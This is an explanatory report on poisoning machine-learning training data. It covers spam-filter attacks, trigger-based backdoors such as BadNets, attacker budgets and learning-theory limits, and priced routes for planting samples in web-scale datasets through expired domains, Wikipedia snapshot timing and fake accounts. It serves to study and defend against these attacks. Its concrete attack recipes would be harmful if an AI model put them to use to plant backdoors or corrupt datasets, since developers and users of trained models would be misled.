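# Data poisoning of machine-learning training sets: threat models, attacker capabilities and the limits of defences that count poisoned samples

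## What data poisoning is

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine-learning model's training data so that the model fails or misbehaves in a way the attacker wants. An attacker can do this without access to the model, by getting material into the data a developer trains it on, such as messages in a mailbox, pages on the web or pictures in a shared collection. A poisoned sample is a training example that an attacker inserted or altered, and the poisoning rate is the share of such samples in the training set.

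### From training set to model

A training set is a collection of examples. In classification, the simplest case, each example pairs an input (an email, a photograph) with a label, the answer the model should give for it (spam or legitimate, stop sign or speed limit). The learner is the procedure that turns this collection into a model. A model is a function f with adjustable numbers inside it, its parameters θ, and a typical learner looks for the parameters that make the total error over the training set as small as possible:

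θ* = argmin over θ of Σᵢ L(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the i-th input, yᵢ is its label, and the loss L measures how far the model's answer is from the label. Language models mostly fit the same pattern, except that nobody has to write the labels. The learner adjusts the model to predict each piece of text from the text before it, so the label is the piece that actually comes next.

The training loss is a sum with one term for each example, regardless of who supplied it. Somebody who supplies 50 of 1,000 examples therefore supplies 50 of the 1,000 terms, and training will allow a little more error elsewhere if that reduces the error on those 50. This is harmless as long as the contributors are honest. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) point out that most learning algorithms assume data from a natural or well-behaved source, an assumption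 that does not hold in security work. They note that an attacker usually cannot access an existing training database but may well be able to provide new data. Malware collectors, for instance, take in whatever reaches their decoy machines.

### A spam filter before and after

Spam filters make the effect easy to compute by hand. Graham (2002), in *A Plan for Spam*, described a filter that starts from a pile of spam and a pile of legitimate mail, counts how often each word occurs in each, and turns the counts into a probability that a message containing the word is spam. The popular filter SpamBayes starts from a similar word score, which Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, write as a formula that simplifies to

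score(w) = s / (s + h)

where s is the share of spam messages that contain the word w and h is the share of legitimate messages that contain it. To judge a whole message, Graham's filter multiplies the scores of its most telling words, multiplies the complements (one minus each score) in the same way, and divides the first product by the sum of the two. Anything above 0.9 counts as spam.

A hypothetical mailbox contains 100 spam and 100 legitimate messages. Its owner is expecting a bid from a building firm called Harlow, and the bid's three distinctive words will be "tender", "scaffolding" and "Harlow". A competitor who wants to stop the owner from seeing the bid sends ten junk emails that each contain all three words. The owner marks them as spam, and the filter retrains.

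| Word | Legitimate messages with it (of 100) | Spam with it before (of 100) | Score before | Spam with it after (of 110) | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tender | 5 | 1 | 0.17 | 11 | 0.67 |
| scaffolding | 4 | 1 | 0.20 | 11 | 0.71 |
| Harlow | 2 | 1 | 0.33 | 11 | 0.83 |
| The whole bid | | | 0.02 | | 0.96 |

The bid goes from almost certainly legitimate to almost certainly spam, although the bid itself has not changed by a letter. Nor did anyone mislabel anything: the planted messages really were junk. Seven of them would have been enough to cross the 0.9 line. In a mailbox ten times the size with the same proportions the competitor would need 66, because this learner works only with shares. (SpamBayes itself is less crude. It pulls the scores of rare words towards a neutral value and combines scores with a different statistical test, but a higher word score still never lowers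 the score of the message.)

Words that do not appear in the planted messages become slightly weaker signs of spam, because they now occur in a smaller share of it. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, tested an attack that relied only on this effect. He fed a filter junk emails that each contained one random eight-letter word, to lower the score of every real spam word. The attack barely worked, as 341,700 extra messages got only 101 of 3,417 real spams delivered. Two attacks on the same kind of learner can therefore differ greatly in how many poisoned samples they need, depending on how well the attacker chooses them.

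### Three goals

Attackers want different things from a poisoned model, and the differences matter for anyone trying to notice the attack.

An availability attack lowers the model's overall performance. Nelson and colleagues' example is the dictionary attack, in which the attacker sends emails containing an entire English dictionary, or the 90,000 most frequent words from a collection of Usenet postings. Once the filter has trained on these emails as spam, ordinary words count against every legitimate message. With 101 such emails in a training set of 10,000, about 1%, the filter lost so much accuracy that most users would gain nothing from using it. Measured in words and other tokens rather than emails, however, the attacker controlled most of the data, because the emails are so long that 204 of them contained more than six times as many tokens as the whole original dataset.

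In a targeted attack the attacker wants a wrong output on particular inputs and leaves those inputs unmodified. The Harlow example is one, modelled on what Nelson and colleagues call the focused attack. In their experiment 300 attack emails went into a mailbox of 5,000, and an attacker who could guess only 30% of the words in the target email still changed the filter's verdict on 60% of the targets. There were just 20 targets, so the percentage is rough. (Their labels differ from the ones used here: they speak of an "availability" violation whenever legitimate mail gets blocked, so for them the focused attack is one too.)

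A backdoor is behaviour that a model learns from poisoned data and shows only when the input contains a trigger, such as a phrase or a visual pattern. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a detector on photographs of American traffic signs, adding copies of stop signs with a yellow square the size of a sticky note and the label "speed limit". The model classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. This figure is the attack success rate, the share of test inputs on which the attacker's intended behaviour occurs. They then stuck a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a model trained without poisoned data, so a routine test would not have revealed the backdoor. Testing each type of sign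 separately might have, because accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9%.

*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (Khan and Abusaqer, 2026) compares visible and hidden poisoning on small image sets with 8,000 training examples each. Giving 20% of the handwritten digits random wrong labels reduced the accuracy of logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, from 90% to 83%. Stamping a white square on 20% of the digits and relabelling those as zero instead left accuracy on clean digits at 89.8%, but the classifier labelled 98.8% of stamped test digits as zero. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, lost very little accuracy from the wrong labels but learned the backdoor perfectly on the digits. The experiments used toy models, a conspicuous trigger and high poisoning rates, but the forest result is still a good reason not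 to infer resistance to backdoors from resistance to noisy labels.

### Attacks that are not poisoning

Much of what people loosely call poisoning happens after training. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the input at run time and leaves the model unchanged. In one such attack, described in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, Wittel and Wu took a short spam message that SpamBayes easily recognised and added 100 common English words to it. SpamBayes classified 943 of 1,000 such variants as legitimate and was unsure about the other 57. A second filter, CRM114, caught them all.

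The boundary between evasion and poisoning is less clear in systems that keep learning. A spam email padded to get past a filter is evasion, but if the filter later trains on it, it is also a poisoned sample. Wittel and Wu left the effect of such retraining as an open question. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) identifies classifiers that retrain on data gathered during use as possible poisoning targets, and assumes that a poisoning attack leaves the test inputs unchanged. That assumption fits availability and targeted attacks, but not backdoors, which require both poisoned training samples and someone to present the trigger later.

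Prompt injection is also a run-time attack. The attacker hides instructions in text that a language model reads while it works, such as a web page that a user wants summarised, and the model follows them. The parameters do not change, so a new session without that page is unaffected, whereas a poisoned model carries the behaviour to every user. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, sort attacks by whether data or models act on each other, and so put poisoning in the same class as jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to bypass its safety rules. That grouping is reasonable for their purpose but too coarse for asking how many poisoned samples an attacker needs, since jailbreaks and injected prompts add nothing to the training set.

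Tampering with finished weights (most of a neural network's parameters) is the last related attack, and *BadNets* includes both it and data poisoning. In the paper's scenario, a customer pays someone else to train a model, or downloads one, and the dishonest trainer can change the training procedure at will or even set the parameters by hand. Gu and colleagues mostly used poisoned data, but in one experiment they also found the neurons that fired only when the trigger was present and multiplied the weights leading into them by 20. After a simulated customer retrained the model on Swedish signs, its accuracy on signs with the trigger was 45.1%, compared with 61.6% for the backdoored model without the edited weights. Someone who only supplied data could not have made that edit. The two threats also call for different precautions. Checking that a model file is the one its developer released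 will catch swapped weights, but not weights that an honest developer computed from poisoned data.

### Early history

The word "poison" was applied to attacks on spam filters before data poisoning had its present sense. By 2004 personalised statistical filters were common, and spammers were padding their messages with innocent words, a trick known as "Bayes poison" after the statistics the filters used. This was mostly evasion, as was the attack that Graham-Cumming presented at a spam conference at MIT that year. He sent 10,000 spams with random added words to a single user, used hidden remote images to learn which ones had got through, and trained a second filter on the results to find words that would get a spam past the first.

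In *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers* (2004), Stern, Mason and Shepherd corrupted a spam filter's training data by adding about a hundred words, drawn from the thousand most common in English, to every spam message in a public test collection. The filter still caught all the spam, but its precision, the proportion of messages marked as spam that really were spam, fell from 84.7% to 67.1% because legitimate mail uses common words too. They did not think the danger was immediate, because their attacker wrote all the spam in the collection. In practice, that would require all the most active spammers to cooperate, and any who stopped cooperating would get more mail delivered than the rest. Filters that had been trained for a long time would also be slow to change. Graham-Cumming, reviewing the published attacks two years later, called poisoning real but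 "either impractical or defeatable".

That verdict was based on attacks that needed a lot of data, and later attacks needed less and less. Biggio and colleagues attacked the support vector machine, a standard classifier that separates two classes with a boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples of each. They took one example, flipped its label, and adjusted its pixels step by step in whatever direction most increased the classifier's errors. In the runs they show, adding a single such point to 100 training images of handwritten digits raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. Their attacker knew the learning algorithm and the entire training set, which they concede is generally unrealistic but defend as a worst case.

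The backdoor papers of 2017 turned to deep neural networks. A few months after *BadNets*, *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) considered an attacker with nearly no privileges, who knows neither the model nor any of the existing training data and can only add a few samples. Against face-recognition systems, about 50 poisoned photographs among some 600,000 were enough to create a backdoor with an attack success rate above 90%, and a pair of reading glasses could serve as the trigger. Five were enough for a narrower backdoor, which makes the model misclassify inputs resembling one chosen image. Chen and colleagues note that earlier work had mostly considered attackers who supply a significant part of the training set, such as 20%, whereas 50 photographs made up less than 0.01% of theirs.

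Gu and colleagues similarly describe the usual premise of the older research: the attacker can influence some fixed proportion of the data. A defence needs some such limit, because someone who writes the whole training set can decide what the model learns. But the learner does nothing to enforce the limit. Price doesn't enforce it for email either, since, as Graham observed, sending spam costs the sender practically nothing. Before judging any defence, one therefore has to ask what the defender may assume about how much data an attacker can add.

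## How an attacker's capability is modelled

A threat model is the set of assumptions a defender makes about what an attacker wants, what they know, what they can change and how much of it they can change. All of these except the goal are matters of degree. An attacker who knows more or controls more can do everything a weaker one can, so a guarantee against the stronger attacker also covers the weaker. Researchers therefore often assume an attacker who knows far more than anyone expects a real attacker to know.

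### What the attacker knows

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes three levels of attacker knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data, the type of model and the settings used in training. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system, but may be able to send the model inputs and see its answers. A gray-box attacker falls between the two and may, for example, know the type of model but not its parameters, or have data resembling the training set. Gray-box attackers often train their own model, design poisoned samples against it, and rely on those samples also working on the real one.

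Biggio and colleagues' attacker was white-box, while Chen and colleagues' was close to black-box. The distinction is less clear for Nelson and colleagues' spam attacks, which Vassilev and colleagues count as white-box, although an attacker who emails an entire dictionary needs to know very little about the contents of the mailbox. Attackers who know less can also need more poisoned samples. Vassilev and colleagues warn that blindly flipping labels, a simple black-box attack, may take a large percentage of poisoned samples to reduce a model's overall performance.

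An adaptive attacker also knows the defence and designs the poisoned samples to get past it. Vassilev and colleagues treat knowledge of the defence as part of white-box knowledge. In their account of evasion attacks, they describe how Tramèr and colleagues got past 13 published defences by designing attacks for each one. Testing the defences only against well-known attacks would have missed these weaknesses. An attacker who knows which feature a filter uses to identify poisoned samples could get past it in the same way.

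### What the attacker controls

The NIST taxonomy defines data poisoning by training data control, the power to insert or modify some of the training samples. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that also need control of test inputs. They list control of the model and control of the source code as further capabilities, but someone who only supplies data has neither.

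One item on their list, the "label limit", is a restriction on the attacker, who chooses the input while somebody else assigns the label. For instance, anyone can submit a file to a platform that collects malware, but antivirus signatures or some other outside method determines its label. This is the usual setting for a clean-label attack, in which every poisoned sample carries a label that looks correct. The competitor in the Harlow example worked under the same restriction, because the owner of the mailbox assigned the labels. A dishonest annotator has the opposite restriction and can change the labels but not the pictures.

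In *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025) find the NIST taxonomy needlessly complex. It sorts attacks by type of system and by objective, so the same technique appears under several headings. They merge five of its entries into a single class of data poisoning. This makes the list easier to use, but a more important problem for judging defences is that, in the taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues define training data control as control of "a subset of the training data" without specifying the subset's size.

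A mathematical guarantee cannot leave it open. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, write T(D) for the collection of all training sets into which the attacker could turn the clean set D. In one version the attacker may modify up to n samples, but only within fixed distances of the original features and labels. Setting the label distance to zero gives an attacker who can change only features, and setting the feature distance to zero gives one who can only flip labels. In the other version the attacker throws out up to n samples and puts the same number of arbitrary ones in their place. The worst possible attack is then the solution of

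maximise J(M(D′)) over all D′ in T(D)

where M is the training procedure and J measures the attacker's success, for example by counting test errors. The maximum runs over every permitted training set, so it makes no difference how the attacker arrived at theirs. It even covers an attacker who watches the model during training and changes their objective along the way, which is a different kind of adaptation from knowing the defence.

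The guarantee holds only for one set of starting parameters and one order of the data, with each substitute taking the original's place in that order. Sosnin and colleagues obtained exact results only for small linear models. The guarantee also assumes that the training set stays the same size, so it does not cover an attacker who only adds samples, as the spammers did. Wang and Luan instead define the poisoned set as the clean set plus m new points, which allows additions but not removals.

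### The standard budget

A common way to cover both is to count insertions and removals together. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, give the typical definition, under which the attacker may produce any training set D′ that satisfies

D ⊕ D′ = |(D ∖ D′) ∪ (D′ ∖ D)| ≤ τ

D ∖ D′ contains the samples in the clean set D that are missing from the poisoned set D′, and D′ ∖ D contains the samples that are new in D′. The total number of samples in both, called the size of the symmetric difference, is the smallest number of insertions and removals that turns D into D′. Identical copies have to be counted separately, or adding a thousand copies of one junk email would count as one insertion. The attack budget τ is the limit on this total. The attack succeeds if training on some D′ within the budget produces a model that gets a chosen input wrong.

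Inserting or removing a sample counts as one change. Replacing a sample counts as two, and so does altering its label or a few pixels, because this removes the original and inserts a new sample. Khan and Abusaqer stamped and relabelled 20% of their 8,000 training digits, which altered 1,600 samples and required a budget of 3,200. Adding 1,600 stamped copies and keeping the originals would have required only 1,600. A guarantee for τ = 100 covers 100 inserted samples but only 50 altered ones, so the defences in two papers may cover different attacks even if both are described as protecting against "100 poisoned samples".

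A defender sees only the received training set, not the clean set D, but the distance between them is the same in both directions. If no change of up to τ insertions and removals to the received set can alter a prediction, then undoing the attack cannot alter it either, because D lies within that distance. The defender can therefore check a prediction without knowing which samples are poisoned, but they still need to know τ.

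The budget is blind to the size of a sample. One of Nelson and colleagues' dictionary emails costs as much as a two-line message.

### A number or a share

Many papers state the budget as a share of the training set instead. If the attacker inserts k samples into a clean set of N, the poisoning rate is k / (N + k), and the larger N gets, the further a fixed number and a fixed share drift apart:

| Clean samples | Poisoning rate with 100 inserted samples | Most insertions within a 1% poisoning rate |
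|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.99% | 101 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 10,101 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1,010,101 |

A defender can assume that an attacker is limited to a fixed share of the training set or to a fixed number of poisoned samples. The choice hardly matters with 10,000 clean samples, but with 100 million, the attacker limited by share can poison about ten thousand times as many samples as the attacker limited by number.

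The choice between a fixed share and a fixed number of poisoned samples also depends on where those samples are assumed to come from. A fixed share is plausible if dishonest contributors turn up in proportion to honest ones, so that collecting more data brings in more of both. A fixed number fits an attacker who can do only a limited amount of work, so that the poisoned share shrinks as the developer collects more data.

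Whether poisoned samples become harmless when they are a smaller share of the training set depends on the learner. In the Harlow example, the filter responds only to shares, so a larger mailbox protects its owner. But Chen and colleagues' backdoor needed about 50 photographs, and an attacker allowed 1% of their training set could have added more than a hundred times as many. For language models, we can find out whether the number or the share matters only by measuring it.

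### Malicious noise

Learning theorists were proving limits on the share of corrupted examples a learner can tolerate decades before the backdoor papers of 2017. They worked in Valiant's framework of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, in which the learner requests examples drawn at random from a fixed but unknown distribution. For any such distribution, the learner must have a high probability of finding a rule whose error on further examples from it is below a target ε. In 1985 Valiant extended the framework to malicious errors, where each request independently has a fixed probability of returning arbitrary data.

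Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, asked how large that probability β can be before learning becomes impossible. Their adversary has unlimited computing power and knows the correct rule, the distribution and the internal state of the learner. The adversary cannot choose when the errors happen, however. In 10,000 requests at a rate of 1% they get roughly 100 chances, typically give or take ten. Even so, for nearly any class of rules worth learning, Kearns and Li proved that the learner can succeed only if

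β < ε / (1 + ε)

For a target error of 5% the limit is 0.05/1.05, or about 4.8%. For 10% it is about 9.1%.

The proof constructs two situations that the learner cannot distinguish, which a simplified example with email illustrates. Suppose that 5% of a user's mail consists of invoices, and that the learner classifies the rest correctly but has no information about whether this user regards invoices as legitimate or as spam. It receives 2,100 messages, of which 100 (4.8%) come from the adversary. The 2,000 honest messages include 100 invoices, all labelled "legitimate". The adversary's 100 messages are all invoices labelled "spam".

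The learner now has 100 invoices with each label. If the user had instead regarded invoices as spam, the adversary could have planted 100 labelled "legitimate", and the learner would have been trained on the same data. Whichever label it assigns to invoices, it misclassifies all of them in one of the two cases, and invoices make up 5% of the mail.

Collecting more messages does not help, because both piles of invoices grow together. More data does help below the limit, but the amount needed grows quickly as the rate approaches it. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* shows that the learner needs on the order of ε/Δ² + d/Δ examples, where Δ is the gap between the actual rate and the limit and d measures how rich the class of rules is. Halving the gap quadruples the first term.

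Tossing a coin helps, because a filter that decides each invoice at random gets only half of them wrong, an error of 2.5% in both of the cases above. *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* gives an algorithm of this kind that tolerates rates slightly above ε/(1+ε). Kearns and Li's remark that their results also hold for rules that toss coins is therefore wrong for this limit, though the correction is small and doesn't change the general picture.

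Kearns and Li also show that, for a finite class of rules, choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples works whenever β is below ε/4 (1.25% for a target error of 5%), given enough examples. However, finding that rule may take impractically long.

These limits are so tight because an attacker chooses the bad data. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) notes that many efficient algorithms can reach any desired accuracy when labels flip at random, at any rate clearly below one half. Random flips at a rate of 4.8% would spoil about five invoices in a hundred, and the majority would still be obvious. The share of bad data therefore tells us little about the harm unless we also know whether someone chose it.

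Meeting the theory's error target, ε, does not rule out a backdoor, because ε is an average over the natural distribution. Kearns and Li accept that a learner may ignore inputs that almost never occur in that distribution. A stop sign with a yellow square on it is such an input, so a learner could meet its 5% target and still have a backdoor with an attack success rate of 100%.

### Nasty noise

In the malicious model, the adversary cannot choose which honest examples to replace. Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (2002) removed that restriction in *PAC learning with nasty noise*. In their model, the learner requests m examples, and the adversary sees all of them before the learner does. The adversary then removes a fraction of the examples, choosing which ones, and adds the same number of arbitrary examples.

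In the mailbox example, the adversary can now target the invoices directly, replacing 50 of the 100 invoices among 2,000 honest messages with 50 invoices labelled "spam". The learner again has equal numbers of invoices with each label and cannot decide, but the adversary has changed only 2.5% of the data. In general, a deterministic rule cannot guarantee an error below about twice the nasty noise rate, so the tolerable share of corrupted data is roughly half what it was under malicious noise.

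The two attacks are the same size when measured by symmetric difference. The malicious adversary added 100 messages to 2,000 honest ones, and the nasty adversary made 50 replacements, each of which counts as two changes. Some of the apparent difference between the models therefore comes from how changes are counted. The remaining difference is that the nasty adversary can choose which honest messages to replace. Sosnin and colleagues also give their attacker this freedom when they allow arbitrary substitutions.

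### Why the limit should hold

Each of these models takes the limit as an input. Kearns and Li motivate theirs with an occasionally faulty teacher and with unreliable communication equipment. An engineer can measure how often equipment fails, and that rate does not rise because somebody has built a better learner, but a person planting samples decides how many to plant. Kearns and Li recognised part of this difficulty. They do not expect anyone to know the true error rate and think it may well vary over time, so they give their learner only an upper bound, which somebody still has to supply.

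Wang and Feizi argue that in many practical settings nobody can reliably limit the number of samples an attacker poisons. If a developer scrapes data from the internet, an attacker can always post more. If users contribute the data, one attacker can pose as many users, which is called a Sybil attack. Defences often leave little room for underestimating the number of poisoned samples, since by their account the amount a defence tolerates can be 0.1% of the dataset or less. They propose instead to limit how early the attack began and how long it lasted.

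*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) makes a related criticism, that evaluations of attacks on machine learning in general concentrate on whether an attack works technically and overlook whether a particular person could carry it out against a particular system. It proposes a questionnaire that a system's owner fills in with one threat actor in mind, such as an employee, a customer or an outsider. Each answer rates how far a condition for an attack is met, on a scale from zero to one. The answers help the owner decide which threats to deal with first, but they do not provide a value for τ.

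Such a value of τ has to come from something scarce. Suppose a company employs 500 annotators whose identities it has checked, gives each of them 200 images to label, and assumes that no more than three are working together. The three can change at most 600 labels, so τ = 1,200, and anyone who doubts the figure can dispute the assumption of three. No comparable calculation is possible for pages scraped from the open web, because neither the number of contributors nor the number of pages each can post is fixed. The only limit on the attacker is how difficult or expensive it is to get each additional sample into the training set.

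## How poisoned samples reach a training set and what they cost

Most research on poisoning assumes that the attacker can already change the training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked how an attacker would get poisoned samples into a large dataset and what it would cost, which depends on the route.

### Publishing a page

The simplest route is to publish a page and wait for a crawler, a program that follows links and copies pages, to collect it. The first page takes some writing and perhaps a few dollars for a domain name, but software can write the next thousand for almost nothing. *Poisoning scraperbots with iocaine* (Alden, 2026) describes a free program that site owners use to feed generated nonsense to crawlers in the hope of making scraping unprofitable.

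This attacker cannot be sure that a developer will ever crawl the site or keep what the crawler collects. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* points out that AI companies filter and review their data long before training. If one page in 50 gets through at random, an attacker who needs 100 poisoned samples can publish 5,000 pages. But publishing more pages doesn't help if the filter rejects them for something they all share.

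Carlini and colleagues found two ways around the uncertainty. Both work because some dataset makers announce what their datasets contain, or when they will collect the data, before anyone trains on them.

### Buying expired domains

LAION-400M, a dataset for training image models, is a list of about 408 million web addresses of pictures, each with a caption. The pictures stay on the original websites because copying and republishing so many would raise problems of storage, privacy and copyright. Each developer who wants the dataset therefore has to download the pictures separately. Split-view poisoning exploits the difference between what the dataset's maintainers saw at an address and what a developer finds there later.

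Website owners only lease their domain names. When an owner stops paying, anybody can take over the name and put different pictures at the old addresses. The new owner cannot change the list or its captions, so this attacker works under a version of the "label limit". (The listed address is also older than the picture it now leads to, which complicates any defence based on timestamps.)

To find out what this would cost, Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets, checked which expired ones were for sale, and ranked those by the number of pictures per dollar. For $60 they could have taken control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or of COYO-700M, a similar dataset. That is about 41,000 pictures in the first and 75,000 in the second. They put the share available for $1,000 at 0.02% to 0.79%, depending on the dataset, although the paper's own table has somewhat lower figures, from 0.01%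 to 0.61%. The table's figures are minimums, so the prices calculated from them here are maximums:

| Dataset | Released | Pictures listed | Share for $1,000 | Pictures for $1,000 | Price per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 0.32% | 190 | $5.20 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 0.61% | 610 | $1.60 |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 0.08% | 2,600 | $0.38 |
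| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.05% | 204,000 | $0.005 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 0.10% | 747,000 | $0.001 |

For $1,000, an attacker can poison a smaller share of the two largest datasets than of the two smallest, but hundreds or thousands of times more samples. This helps an attacker who needs a fixed number of poisoned samples rather than a fixed share of the data. Replacing an image counts twice towards the budget τ, so a guarantee for LAION-400M would need a τ of about 82,000 to cover the poisoning an attacker could buy for $60.

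The price per image rises as the attacker buys more, because the domains with the most images per dollar go first. In LAION-400M, the first $60 buys images at about 0.15 cents each and the next $940 at roughly 0.6 cents. The supply is also limited. Only 0.71% of the images, about 2.9 million, were on expired domains, and not all of those domains were for sale. The share on expired domains grows as a dataset ages, and it was 6.48% for PubFig, the oldest of the ten datasets. Even a new dataset is exposed. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day it was released, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that cost less than $1,000 in total.

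This attack works only if developers are still downloading the datasets. To check whether they were, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests, answering them only with error messages. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

They also tested whether an attacker who controls pictures but not captions can do any damage. In a private copy of LAION-400M, they chose ten words, such as "apple", and for each word replaced 1,000 pictures whose captions contained it with copies of a single unrelated picture. They then trained an OpenCLIP model, which learns to match pictures with text, on this copy. The model gave six of the ten chosen pictures the attacker's label, although each had taken up only 0.00025% of the dataset. In a second test they used captions that the dataset marked as unsafe, and an image generator's safety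 filter then classified nine of ten harmless pictures as unsuitable. Ten pictures is a small sample in both cases. The domains for all ten words cost at most $1,000, or up to ten cents per picture, which is more than the average price because the attacker needed pictures with suitable captions.

To check whether anyone had already carried out this attack, Carlini and colleagues searched Conceptual Captions 3M and LAION-400M for domains where both the owner and the pictures had changed. They found one, owned by a domain-name speculator who was showing advertisements. For LAION-400M they could inspect only a few thousand of the 4.2 million domains with altered pictures, so they could have missed a small attack.

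### Editing just before a snapshot

Wikipedia forbids crawlers from scraping its live pages and instead publishes regular snapshots of the whole encyclopedia, which developers use for training. Volunteers usually revert vandalism within minutes, so a malicious edit made at a random time will rarely end up in a snapshot. In frontrunning poisoning, the attacker makes the edit shortly before the snapshot reaches the article. The snapshot then keeps the poisoned text even if volunteers revert the live page.

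A snapshot of the English Wikipedia takes nearly a day and copies the articles in a regular order. Carlini and colleagues could usually predict when it would reach a given article to within about half an hour. To allow for further uncertainty in their records, they assumed that an attacker could edit within an hour of that moment on average. A malicious edit misses the snapshot if it is made after the article is copied or reverted before then, and about 32% of reversions take longer than an hour. Using cautious assumptions about both kinds of failure, they estimated that 6.5% of malicious edits would get into the snapshot. For 35 other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Most were easier targets than English because smaller encyclopedias have more predictable snapshots.

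Carlini and colleagues calculated these figures from old edit records, without editing Wikipedia themselves. They expect limits on editing speed and bans on offending IP addresses to keep a real attacker below 6.5% of Wikipedia.

Editing Wikipedia is free, but at a success rate of 6.5% an attacker needs about 15 edits for each poisoned article. Poisoning 100 articles would take about 1,500 edits, and volunteers would notice and publicly revert nearly all of them. Wikipedia is therefore a poor route for large attacks, but a better one for an attacker who needs only a few poisoned articles and can keep trying.

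### The fixes and who adopted them

The proposed fix for split-view poisoning is a cryptographic hash, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if any byte of the file does. The maintainers publish each picture's hash along with its address, and the downloading program discards any picture that doesn't match. This blocks the attack if the maintainers computed the hash before the attacker took over the address.

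Checking pictures against hashes of the original files also discards a lot of clean data, because websites routinely resize and recompress their pictures. Of the 3.3 million pictures in Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original files. Some hashes tolerate small changes and would keep more of the pictures, but attackers can design poisoned pictures to match those hashes.

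After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, six datasets began publishing hashes: LAION-400M, the three parts of its successor LAION-5B, Conceptual Captions 3M and Conceptual 12M. The researchers also added an option to check hashes to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests to their domains. The check is still optional, and many people prefer a more accurate model to a more secure one. PubFig and FaceScrub had published hashes for years, but most of the popular download scripts ignored them. After the paper first appeared, three more large datasets came out without hashes.

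That was the position in 2024, when the paper appeared at a conference. The number of developers who check hashes in 2026 is unknown, because publishing a hash leaves no record of whether anyone compared it with a downloaded file. The conference's reviewers complained that the attack works only where standard protections are missing. Carlini and colleagues gave a good, if slightly exaggerated, reply that every large dataset released in the previous decade lacked those protections.

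For Wikipedia, they suggested taking the snapshot in random order. If the snapshot takes T hours and volunteers need Δ hours to find a malicious edit, an edit made at a random time fails for a share 1 − Δ/T of the articles. With their average of 2.5 hours for Δ and a 24-hour snapshot, that share is about 90%. They also suggested holding each snapshot back for a day and applying any corrections that trusted moderators make in that time. They estimated that moderators catch about 50% of vandalism within five minutes and 90% within a day.

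Neither method helps much with articles that few people watch or with changes that look fine to a human reader. Researchers at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the vulnerability, but Carlini and colleagues do not report that the foundation changed its snapshots.

Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, has no moderators and no trusted original to compare a page with. A developer could trust only material that appears on many different websites. An attacker would then need to place the poisoned material on many websites, or make it look as if they had.

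### Accounts and Sybil attacks

The same problem arises wherever users supply the data, whether as forum posts, reported spam or ratings of a chatbot's answers. Each extra contribution takes a few seconds of typing, or no effort if a program does it. Limiting how much each account can contribute works only if accounts are hard to get, because otherwise an attacker can open many of them (a Sybil attack).

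If an account costs a dollars and may contribute k samples, each sample costs a/k dollars. Suppose a service accepts 20 ratings from each account, and a new account costs 50 cents, including a phone number to verify it. Each rating then costs 2.5 cents, and an attacker can buy 40,000 of them for $1,000. Cutting the limit to ten ratings doubles the price but halves the number the service can collect from its most active honest users. Using a rating only if three accounts agree on it triples the price. A serious identity check would do more than either, because it raises the price of an account and may also limit how many accounts one person can hold.

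Carlini and colleagues' figure of about 90% for random snapshots is based on the assumption that no attacker restores a malicious edit each time a volunteer removes it. Somebody with enough accounts could do this.

Platforms also look for accounts that act together. A Reddit spokesperson told AdNews (*Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems*, 2026) that recent improvements had caught around 25,000 fake posts and comments and reduced users' exposure to spam by 20%. A developer who trains on Reddit posts cannot use those figures to estimate how many poisoned samples an attacker could insert, because they exclude undetected fakes.

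### Annotators, automatic labels and synthetic data

A dishonest annotator spends nothing on each extra wrong label and earns a wage for it. The employer limits how many labels an annotator can spoil by deciding how much work each person gets. In the earlier example of 500 annotators with 200 images each, three people working together could spoil 600 labels.

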